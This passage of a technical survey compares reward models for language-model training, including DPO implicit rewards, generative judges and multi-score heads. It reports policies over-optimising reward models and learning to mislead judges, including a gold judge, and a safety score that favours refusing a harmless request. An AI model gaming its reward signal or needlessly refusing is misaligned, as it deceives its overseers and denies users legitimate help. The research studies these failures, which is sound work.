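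Razin and colleagues tested what a real network learns using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but computer scientists know no fast method for finding one in large graphs. The team generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs with ten vertices each, and paired an ordering of the vertices that forms a Hamiltonian cycle with one that does not. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model.

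Both models ranked all the training pairs correctly. On the test graphs, the implicit model had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit one 0.980. When asked to write a cycle for each graph, the implicit model produced no correct ones. Either its margins were small, or it separated only the vertex orderings in the dataset and not other text it might write. Either way, it learned to verify cycles without learning to generate them. Razin and colleagues leave open whether the difficulty of generation explains why policies trained with DPO sometimes do worse than those trained with reinforcement learning.

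### What one training step changes

Their own explanation comes from working out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other response z. They assume that the backbone is frozen, so only w or the output matrix changes. For the explicit model, the change is

η · g · h_z · ( h_preferred − h_rejected ),

where η is the learning rate, g is one minus the predicted probability of the observed choice, and each h is the hidden state after a full response. The reward of z rises if its hidden state is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Since hidden states largely encode meaning, z can benefit even if it shares no words with the preferred response.

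For the implicit model, the change is

η · g · β² · [ Σ ρ · ( h_k · h_l ) for the preferred response − Σ ρ · ( h_k · h_l ) for the rejected one ].

The sums run over every pair of a token k in z and a token l in the training response, and h_k and h_l are the hidden states just before those tokens. The coefficient ρ is an indicator (1 if the two tokens are identical, 0 otherwise) minus the probabilities that the model gives each token in the other's place, plus the overlap between the two next-token distributions. It is always positive for identical tokens. It is often negative for different tokens that could each have appeared in the other's place, and a paraphrase contains many such tokens.

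For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the reader agrees with a statement, and labelers preferred "yes" to "no". The words "sure" and "never" are not in the training pairs. The model gives "yes", "no", "sure" and "never" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the hidden state after the prompt has length 1. The overlap term is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.3. For "sure", ρ is −0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.3 against "yes" and −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.3 = −0.2 against "no", so its reward changes by −0.3 − (−0.2) = −0.1. The table shows the changes for all four answers, with two-number hidden states for the explicit model. Because the two kinds of reward have different scales, only the signs and the order within a column matter.

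| Answer | Hidden state after the answer | Change in explicit reward (× ηg) | Change in implicit reward (× ηgβ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (preferred) | (1, 0) | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| sure | (0.9, 0.3) | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| no (rejected) | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| never | (−0.9, 0.3) | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The explicit model learns that "sure" is a good answer and "never" a bad one, but the implicit model learns nothing about which is better. Because all the probabilities must sum to 1, raising the probability of "yes" makes every other word, including its synonyms, less probable, while lowering the probability of "no" partly offsets this. "Yes" was more probable to begin with, so the other words become slightly less probable overall.

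### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. It assumes that the backbone is frozen, every training response is a single token, both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough for training to converge. They then test both models on pairs of single-token answers that never occurred as responses in training.

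The implicit model's accuracy on these pairs is exactly 50%, however long it trains and however good the hidden states are, because both unseen answers always have the same reward and a tie counts as half correct. Each training step changes only the rows of the output matrix for the pair's two responses, so the rows for unseen tokens never change. The normalising sum does change, but it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

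The explicit model has only one weight vector, so training on any pair changes the score of every answer. With enough training, the weight vector approaches the direction that separates preferred from rejected hidden states by the widest margin. The model will then correctly rank every new pair that this direction ranks correctly, which could be all of them or none, depending on the hidden states.

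Freezing the backbone is a stronger assumption for the implicit model than for the explicit one. If the backbone trains too, the hidden state after the prompt moves towards the row for "yes" and away from the row for "no". This raises the score of "sure" relative to "never" if the rows of synonyms are similar, as they often are. The theorem excludes this generalisation by assuming a frozen backbone, so only experiments can determine how much it helps.

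### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues trained every weight in all their experiments. The simplest experiment used 80 statements and eight fixed responses, four that agree and four that disagree, with agreement always preferred. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. All of the reward models ranked the original responses perfectly, including on 40 new statements. When the responses were reworded, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

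Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 2% means that the implicit models had learned a rule that reverses the order. The wording probably explains part of this. Two of the four rejected responses begin with "My judgement", and the reworded agreeing responses begin with "My response". Training made "My" less probable as an opening word, which would lower the reward of the responses that should have won. With other paraphrases, accuracy might have been closer to 50%. But an explicit model trained on the same pairs did not make this error, and the error is the kind that the theory predicts for implicit models.

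The larger experiment used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the six models and three random seeds.

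| Test set | Trained on chat: explicit | Implicit | Trained on maths: explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
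| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit model beat the implicit one in all 18 comparisons on paraphrases, 16 of 18 on Spanish translations, and 13 of 18 on French translations. The gap was clearest after training on mathematics. On RewardBench's mathematics questions, which Razin and colleagues treat as the same subject in different words, the explicit models scored 98.8, while the implicit ones did hardly better than chance.

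When tested on a subject they weren't trained on, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. After training on chat, they led by 22 points on RewardBench's mathematics questions and by 8 on code, and tied on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, they led by 14 points on code. Both kinds of model scored below 50% on the chat sets after training on mathematics, so the explicit models' slight lead there means little.

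Razin and colleagues do not explain the implicit models' advantage on new subjects, and it may not reflect better judgement. On RewardBench's mathematics questions, implicit models scored 73.7 after training on chat and 51.5 after training on mathematics. A model that was checking the solutions should not do worse after training on mathematics than after training on chat. The higher score may come from some cue in the wording that the models learned to favour from chat data. The explicit models' score of 98.8 also looks too high for such small models to have reached by checking the mathematics alone.

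The gap of more than 10 points on ordinary UltraFeedback test pairs is harder to reconcile with Lin and colleagues, who found no consistent gap on familiar data. Razin and colleagues argue that even new responses from the same dataset involve a mild change of wording. The small training set may also contribute. With only 2,000 pairs, many words in the test responses will rarely have appeared in training, which should do the most harm to a model that learns about each word separately.

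Razin and colleagues tested two other explanations on Llama 3.1 8B and found support for neither. The implicit reward depends on hidden states from the middle of the response, but an explicit model that averaged all the hidden states was still robust to rewording. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, but removing this term did not make it as robust as the explicit model. Changing the learning rate or β did not affect the pattern either. A reward read from the probability of a verdict token handled rewording about as well as an explicit score, even though it too comes from the output matrix. This supports the idea that the problem comes from scoring the response's own tokens.

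### Choosing between the two

Training a policy with DPO also produces an implicit reward model, with no further training needed. The experiments suggest that training a separate score head is usually still worthwhile if the reward model will score new chat responses. The implicit reward can attach to particular words rather than to what labelers liked about a response, and optimisation makes this worse by favouring responses that contain those words.

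Lin and colleagues tested the effect on a policy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, had it write new responses, labeled them with either an explicit reward model or the policy's own implicit reward, and trained it on the new pairs. After two rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. This agrees with the accuracy results, though it covers only one small policy on one benchmark.

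Explicit models also give the two responses in a pair scores that are further apart, relative to the overall spread of their scores. On UltraFeedback, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for implicit models. The wider gap should help reinforcement learning, which slows when a reward model gives similar scores to all the responses to a prompt.

Using one network as both policy and reward model can also make the two roles conflict. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response only relative to that of the rejected one, so both can become less probable, and some variants add a term to prevent this. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) measured the implicit rewards of several variants on UltraFeedback and on two datasets not used in training. Two variants with such a term, DPO+SFT and DPOP, lost more reward accuracy than the other methods.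 In explicit reward models, by contrast, adding a small text-generation loss improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. This may be because an explicit model has a separate head for the score, while DPO uses the same output layer to score responses and generate text.

### Training the log-ratio on partial answers

Unlike a score at the last token, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so it can score an unfinished answer. This helps find the step where a solution goes wrong. But ordinary training constrains only the total score. If a two-token answer should score 2, token scores of 2 and 0 fit as well as 5 and −3. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) warns that token-level rewards learned only from final outcomes are noisy and often generalise poorly.

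Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, cite the findings on superficial cues but argue that the training target causes the problem, not the log-ratio itself. They score each point in a solution as β times the average log-ratio per token up to that point. Training pushes this score above a fixed margin at every point if the final answer is correct, and below the negative of that margin if it is not. The labels still record only whether the final answer is correct.

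They trained reward models on solutions from their own policies and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must locate errors in solutions written in a different format. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine two error rates into one number; higher is better.

| Backbone | DPO | Implicit, trained on the total | Implicit, trained at every point | Explicit baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
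| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

With the new target, implicit models matched or beat the explicit baseline on all four backbones. The target made much less difference in best-of-n on familiar solutions. With Qwen3 8B, average accuracy was 46.8% with the new target and 46.7% with either of the older ones.

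The better scores also helped to train policies, though not for every model. Qwen3 0.6B trained by reinforcement learning with only an automatic check of the final answer averaged 14.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the DPO reward lowered this to 14.0%, and adding the new reward raised it to 16.3%. For Qwen3 8B the figures were 33.5%, 34.3% and 36.3%, but for Llama 3.2 3B adding the new reward gained only 0.1 points over the automatic check alone. Gao, Chen and colleagues did not test paraphrased answers, so it is unclear whether the new target makes the log-ratio less dependent on particular words or only better at judging unfinished solutions.

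## Reward models that write a verdict

A language model can also score a response by answering a question about it. The developer writes a prompt that contains the user's request and one or two responses, asks how good they are, and takes the score from the model's answer. This generative reward model, which researchers often call a judge, uses the language model's output layer and needs no score head, like an implicit reward model. But its score comes from the probability of a verdict instead of the probability of the response's words.

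### From a question to a score

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, use a simple version. The judge's input starts with an instruction to compare two responses for quality, relevance and clarity, and to return "A" if the first is better and "B" if the second is. The user's prompt and the two responses follow, and the next token is the verdict. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the loss

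loss = −log P( correct letter | instruction, prompt, both responses ),

which is the usual next-token loss of a language model.

This is closely related to the Bradley-Terry loss. Let Z_A and Z_B be the logits of the two letters. If all other tokens have negligible probability, P(A) = σ(Z_A − Z_B). But Z_A and Z_B each depend on both responses, while a score head computes each reward from one response alone. A judge can therefore prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, which scalar rewards cannot do. Its verdict can also change when the two responses swap places.

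Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. Wang, Gan and colleagues get one by comparing the response y with a reference response in both orders:

r(x, y) = ½ · [ P(A | y comes first) + P(B | y comes second) ].

Suppose a judge gives the letter A a probability of 0.9 regardless of the responses. The two terms are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference. A judge with terms of 0.8 and 0.6 gives a score of 0.7.

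A pointwise judge grades one response without seeing any others. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ask the judge for a whole number from 0 to 9. The reward is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the reward is 7.4. So two responses can get different rewards even if 7 is the most likely grade for both.

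The judge can also write an analysis before its verdict. The analysis varies between samples, so developers sometimes sample several and take a majority vote of the verdicts. Preference pairs contain no analyses, so the judge is trained either to imitate those of a stronger model (distillation) or to write its own and earn a reward when the verdict is right (reinforcement learning). *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared these methods on a 4-billion-parameter judge of short stories. Its accuracy was 60.0% without training, 64.7% after distillation and 83.2% after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

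Longer analyses seem to improve a judge's verdicts. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three 8-billion-parameter judges whose analyses averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Their agreement with a gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

### The case for a judge

The main argument for a judge is that it uses what the language model has already learned. It writes its verdict through the model's trained output layer, whereas a new score head starts from random weights. A developer can also change the criteria by editing the instruction, and the judge can work through a calculation before giving a verdict.

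Wang, Gan and colleagues tested the format by training explicit and generative reward models on the same 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table shows their accuracy on new pairs from that collection and on two unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Backbone | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explicit | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
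| Llama 3.1 8B | Explicit, with text-generation loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explicit | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explicit, with text-generation loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

With plain training, the generative models were about 3 points worse on familiar data and 6 points better on RewardBench. Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that overfitting is less likely because reading two responses and an instruction together is a harder task. That is plausible, but they did not test it. In the table, adding a text-generation loss to an explicit model helped the larger backbone but hurt the smaller one, although it had looked very useful in earlier experiments.

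GRAM adds two things to the plain judge. Before any training on labels, the model learns to write both responses to a prompt, one after the other, which requires only unlabeled pairs. The second addition is label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct letter at 90% instead of 100%. If A is correct and d = Z_A − Z_B, the loss becomes

−log σ(d) + ε·d, with ε = 0.1.

This is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the gap d. The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.9, or d is about 2.2, so training lowers the judge's confidence whenever it exceeds 0.9. Label smoothing alone changed the averages on the two unfamiliar benchmarks by less than a point, so most of the gain must come from the unlabeled stage or from combining it with label smoothing.

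The unlabeled stage also reduces the need for human comparisons. After fine-tuning on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, GRAM was 75.6% accurate, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000. In best-of-n sampling with up to 244 samples, the baselines' scores from a separate oracle reward model fell beyond a KL divergence of 3, or about 54 samples. The decline was smaller with GRAM.

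### Compute and the order of responses

An explicit reward model reads each response once. If the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, a judge that compares every pair makes 28 comparisons, or 56 if it sees each pair in both orders. For 16 responses, it makes 120 or 240. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training a policy with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware, so they used pointwise grades in most of their experiments. Written reasoning adds more computation. In their pointwise runs, the judge occupied four machines with eight GPUs each, as many as the policy's training used.

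Judging each pair of responses in both orders doubles the number of judgments but exposes verdicts that depend on position. Raychev and colleagues add the two verdicts instead of averaging them, and discard the pair if the verdicts cancel. This also changes the policy's training data, because it removes the pairs on which that particular judge's verdict flips with the order.

### Why reasoning spoils the graded score

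Written reasoning usually pushes the probability of a positive verdict close to 0 or 1. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a pointwise judge on about 40,000 human-labeled examples and recorded this probability after the reasoning. The probability was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases, above 0.9 in 46.0%, and in between in the other 11.7%.

The analysis usually settles the verdict before the judge reaches the verdict token, so most of the uncertainty is in which analysis the judge happens to write. If 70% of a judge's possible analyses favor response A, a single sample gives a score near 1 or near 0, and almost never 0.7. The standard deviation of this score is 0.46, and averaging eight samples lowers it to 0.16.

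Scores bunched near 1 are also a poor signal for GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and divides by the standard deviation. If all eight responses to a prompt score between 0.989 and 0.991, the division turns tiny and probably meaningless differences into rewards as large as those from a group with widely spread scores.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that their judges ranked responses much better than explicit reward models trained on the same pairs, but that policies trained on verdict probabilities were only slightly better. They therefore discard the probabilities and count wins. In one version, each response gets a fixed reward for every other sampled response it beats. If the verdicts form a cycle, an algorithm looks for the order that contradicts the fewest votes. The other version counts wins against eight anchors, which are responses generated in advance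 by a fixed reference policy. Anchors from the current policy would improve during training, so the same response would get less and less reward.

The table gives results for a Llama 3.1 8B policy that reasons before answering, trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 on two chat benchmarks.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard V2 | Training time (hours) |
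|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Wins against the other samples | 38.7 | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. With 3-billion-parameter judges, averaging the verdict probability over many analyses gave 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2, while counting wins with the same number of judge calls gave 36.4. However, the experiment lacks an important control, because none of the baselines in the table turns an explicit reward model's scores into ranks, which is just as easy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using ranks rather than from using a judge. The training times are also hard to interpret. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, and comparing the responses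 with each other takes only 28, yet the anchor version was faster, presumably because of its implementation.

### Rankings that change with the wording

The *RMGAP* benchmark, whose requests specify a particular response style, also tests whether a reward model ranks responses the same way when a request is reworded. Zhou and Li wrote three equivalent versions of each request. They count a ranking as consistent only if the model puts the four responses in the same order all three times. Random rankings would meet this standard once in 576 attempts on average.

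| Reward model | Correct pairs | Best of four | Consistent rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork explicit model, Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, writes a full ranking | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, grades each response | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, verdict probability | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, writes a full ranking | 58.2 | 36.8 | 1.6 |

The best explicit model and a judge with about 30 times as many parameters are equally accurate, but the explicit model gives the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the judge. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. In training, such inconsistency would mean that the wording of a prompt often changes which response earns the higher reward.

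The way the judge reports its verdict affects both its consistency and its accuracy. When the 235-billion-parameter model graded responses one at a time, its rankings became more consistent but much less accurate. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 66.8% of pairs right with verdict probabilities and 43.8% with grades. The second figure is worse than guessing, probably because whole-number grades often tie and Zhou and Li count a tie as an error.

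The comparison is somewhat unfair to judges. The generative models in this benchmark are prompted general chat models, while the Skywork model was trained on 26 million preference pairs. A judge trained on preferences might do considerably better. Consistency also has no value by itself, since a reward model that always ranked the longest response first would score 100% on it.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

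Raychev and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far of how judges perform in training. They used creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, each labeled by which story had more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabeled about 21,800 other pairs, which the team used to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each size in two forms, one that gives only its verdict and one that reasons first.

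The team trained the policies, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, by online DPO. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the small judge picked one, and the DPO loss moved the policy towards it. Every 10 steps, for about 460 steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with those from other checkpoints and runs, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings.

The judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but training a policy with them usually gave worse results. The table shows how much higher the policy's best gold rating was with the answer-only judge.

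| Policy | Judge | Advantage of answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of eight settings, and averaging each run's five best checkpoints gives the same count. Its mean advantage of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The interval for the difference excludes zero in five of the eight settings, but these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which comparisons the gold judge made. Each setting has one training run per judge, so the variation between runs is unknown.

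Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, ending an average of 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 502. A policy trained with the same judge before the judge had any preference training had reached 542.

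Further training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps and trained a policy with each version. The judge from step 250 produced a better policy than the judge from step 300, although its accuracy was lower (79.2% versus 82.3%).

Increasing the judge's size helped, even beyond the size of the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, moving from a 4- to a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge raised the average of the five best gold ratings from 1,467 to 1,630. The gains were less regular for reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

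These results do not show that reasoning itself harms a judge. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the gold verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, so the gap could come from the training method rather than the reasoning. The gold judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, which may favor policies trained by judges like itself. As a check, a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared the best stories from both kinds of policy on 40 prompts for each of two judge sizes. Policies trained by answer-only judges won 17 of 40 comparisons with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. The total is 42 of 80, or 52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%, so the check is inconclusive.

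A policy with a high gold rating could still write repetitive stories. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

### A study that favors reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues got the opposite result with a different gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it grades. Policies trained with answer-only judges of up to 14 billion parameters soon earned almost the highest possible reward while their gold scores fell. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising. However, these policies raised their scores by learning to mislead judges, including the gold judge, rather than by writing better answers.

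The reasoning judges succeeded only if they had first learned to imitate the gold judge's analyses. Those trained by reinforcement learning alone, as in the creative-writing study, led to the same over-optimisation as answer-only judges. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the best judges in both had learned to imitate the gold judge's output in the format it used. Resemblance to the gold judge could explain both results, and neither study measured human readers' preferences.

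Static agreement with the gold judge was again a poor predictor of training results. A 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge that received written grading criteria from the gold judge had an agreement score of 89.7, compared with 85.9 for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. But the policy trained with the answer-only judge over-optimised, while the gold score of the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept rising.

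### What accuracy on fixed pairs can predict

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven tasks, and the models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This makes sense because best-of-n, like the benchmark, depends only on the order of the scores. In their PPO runs, however, the benchmark scores were useful only for identifying the weakest reward models.

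Other work has found the same gap between benchmark scores and policy quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mostly by making the policy's answers longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

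One reason is that accuracy counts errors without regard to what they do to the policy. Raychev and colleagues show this for DPO. Let Δ be the log-ratio of the better response minus that of the worse one, both measured against the reference model. If the judge picks the wrong response, the gradient of the loss changes by

β · ∇Δ,

which depends on the pair. Consider two judges that are both right 80% of the time. If one errs at random on near-ties, its mistakes mostly cancel. If the other errs whenever the worse response is padded with extra detail, its mistakes all push the policy towards padding. The policy then writes more padded responses, and the judge's accuracy on them falls below the 80% measured at the start.

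Benchmark accuracy can help a designer eliminate weak candidates and choose a reward model for best-of-n, but it can't show how a reward model will score the text that a policy learns to write, or whether the gaps between its scores make a useful training signal. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers an additional test that takes little compute and measures how far a reward model's confidence in the better response drops when the text contains typos or changes format. For training, the safest test is a short policy run with each of the leading candidates, including earlier checkpoints of the same judge. People, or at least a judge from a different model family, should compare the resulting answers.

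## Heads that output several scores or a distribution

Most reward models give each response a single score, which can hide disagreement. Suppose people value four responses on a scale from −2 to 2 and split evenly into two groups with different tastes. Each person always picks the response they value more.

| Response | Value to each group | Wins against good | Against mediocre | Against poor | Against divisive | Average win rate |
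|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 1 | – | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 0, 0 | 0% | – | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Poor | −1, −1 | 0% | 0% | – | 50% | 17% |
| Divisive | 2, −2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | 50% |

A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these comparisons gives the mediocre response and the divisive one the same score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. In the comparisons, the mediocre response never beats the good one and the divisive response beats it half the time, but a single score per response cannot express this difference.

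Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention a grant for low-income families. If 20% of users come from such families and value this information at 10 points more than the alternative, while the other 80% value it at 1 point less, the information is worth 1.2 points more on average. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so its Bradley-Terry reward is 1.39 lower. If the low-income users valued it at only 1 point more, the average would be −0.6, but the labels would be the same. So no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the average value. Bradley-Terry rewards do rank responses by average value if people's disagreement is independent and has the same distribution for every response.

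Labelers can also disagree because they apply different criteria. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, half of the labels record which response was more helpful and half which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time, but its scores identified the more helpful response no better than chance.

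### One score for each quality

An attribute head gives a response separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. It is usually a linear layer with several outputs, trained by regression to match ratings of each quality. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that ratings contain information that comparisons discard. Converting ratings to pairs makes a 5 against a 1 look the same as a 3 against a 2.

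Best-of-n and reinforcement learning still need one number, so the developer has to weight the scores. Fixed weights can rank a worse response above a better one. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and the safety head gives a good answer a low score because of the wording. The answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a refusal gets 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, the refusal scores higher, at 0.60 to the answer's 0.55. Weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety would give the answer 0.83 and the refusal 0.36, but the same weights would be dangerous for a question about poisons.

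Wang, Xiong and colleagues used a small network, called a gate, to set the weight of each score based on the prompt. They built their reward model, ArmoRM, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that another team had trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They froze this backbone, stored its hidden states, and fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs to ratings from eight datasets. The layer has only about 78,000 parameters, and they fitted it with an ordinary regression solver, without a GPU.

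Most of the 19 scores rose with the verbosity score, which is one of the 19. From each score they therefore subtracted a multiple λ of the verbosity score, chosen so that the rank correlation between the two was zero on UltraFeedback. The final reward is

R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) · ( rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢ · r_verbosity(x, y) ),

where the gate's weights gᵢ are never negative and sum to 1. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets and left everything else frozen.

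During this last stage, they multiplied the reward difference by a learned constant that started at 100. The constant matters because ArmoRM's scores lie so close together. *reward-lens* reports typical gaps between the better and worse response of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, compared with 4 to 10 for an older Skywork model with a single score. A gap of 0.05 gives a predicted preference of 51% without the constant and 99% with a constant of 100. Anyone who replaces one of these models with the other in reinforcement learning also has to rescale the KL penalty.

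ArmoRM's weights are fixed for any one prompt, and a weighted sum of linear scores is itself linear, so ArmoRM is a linear head whose direction changes with the prompt. It can give a quality weight for some prompts and none for others, but because the weights are never negative, it cannot reward politeness for one user and penalise it for another.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, against 83.6 for the model it started from. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the design, because ArmoRM was also trained on many new ratings and pairs, and the comparison doesn't include a single-score head trained on the same data. The gate may add little. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) removed the gate from a similar model in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, and its RewardBench average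 fell only from 92.9 to 92.6.

Researchers still use ArmoRM, partly because it offers many ready-made objectives. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains policies on mixtures of two of ArmoRM's scores and tests them on three others. But single-score models have done very well on text. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues name the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-score model, as the leader on RewardBench 2. Its performance probably depends more on its curated training data than on how many scores it outputs.

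### Training the scores together or in stages

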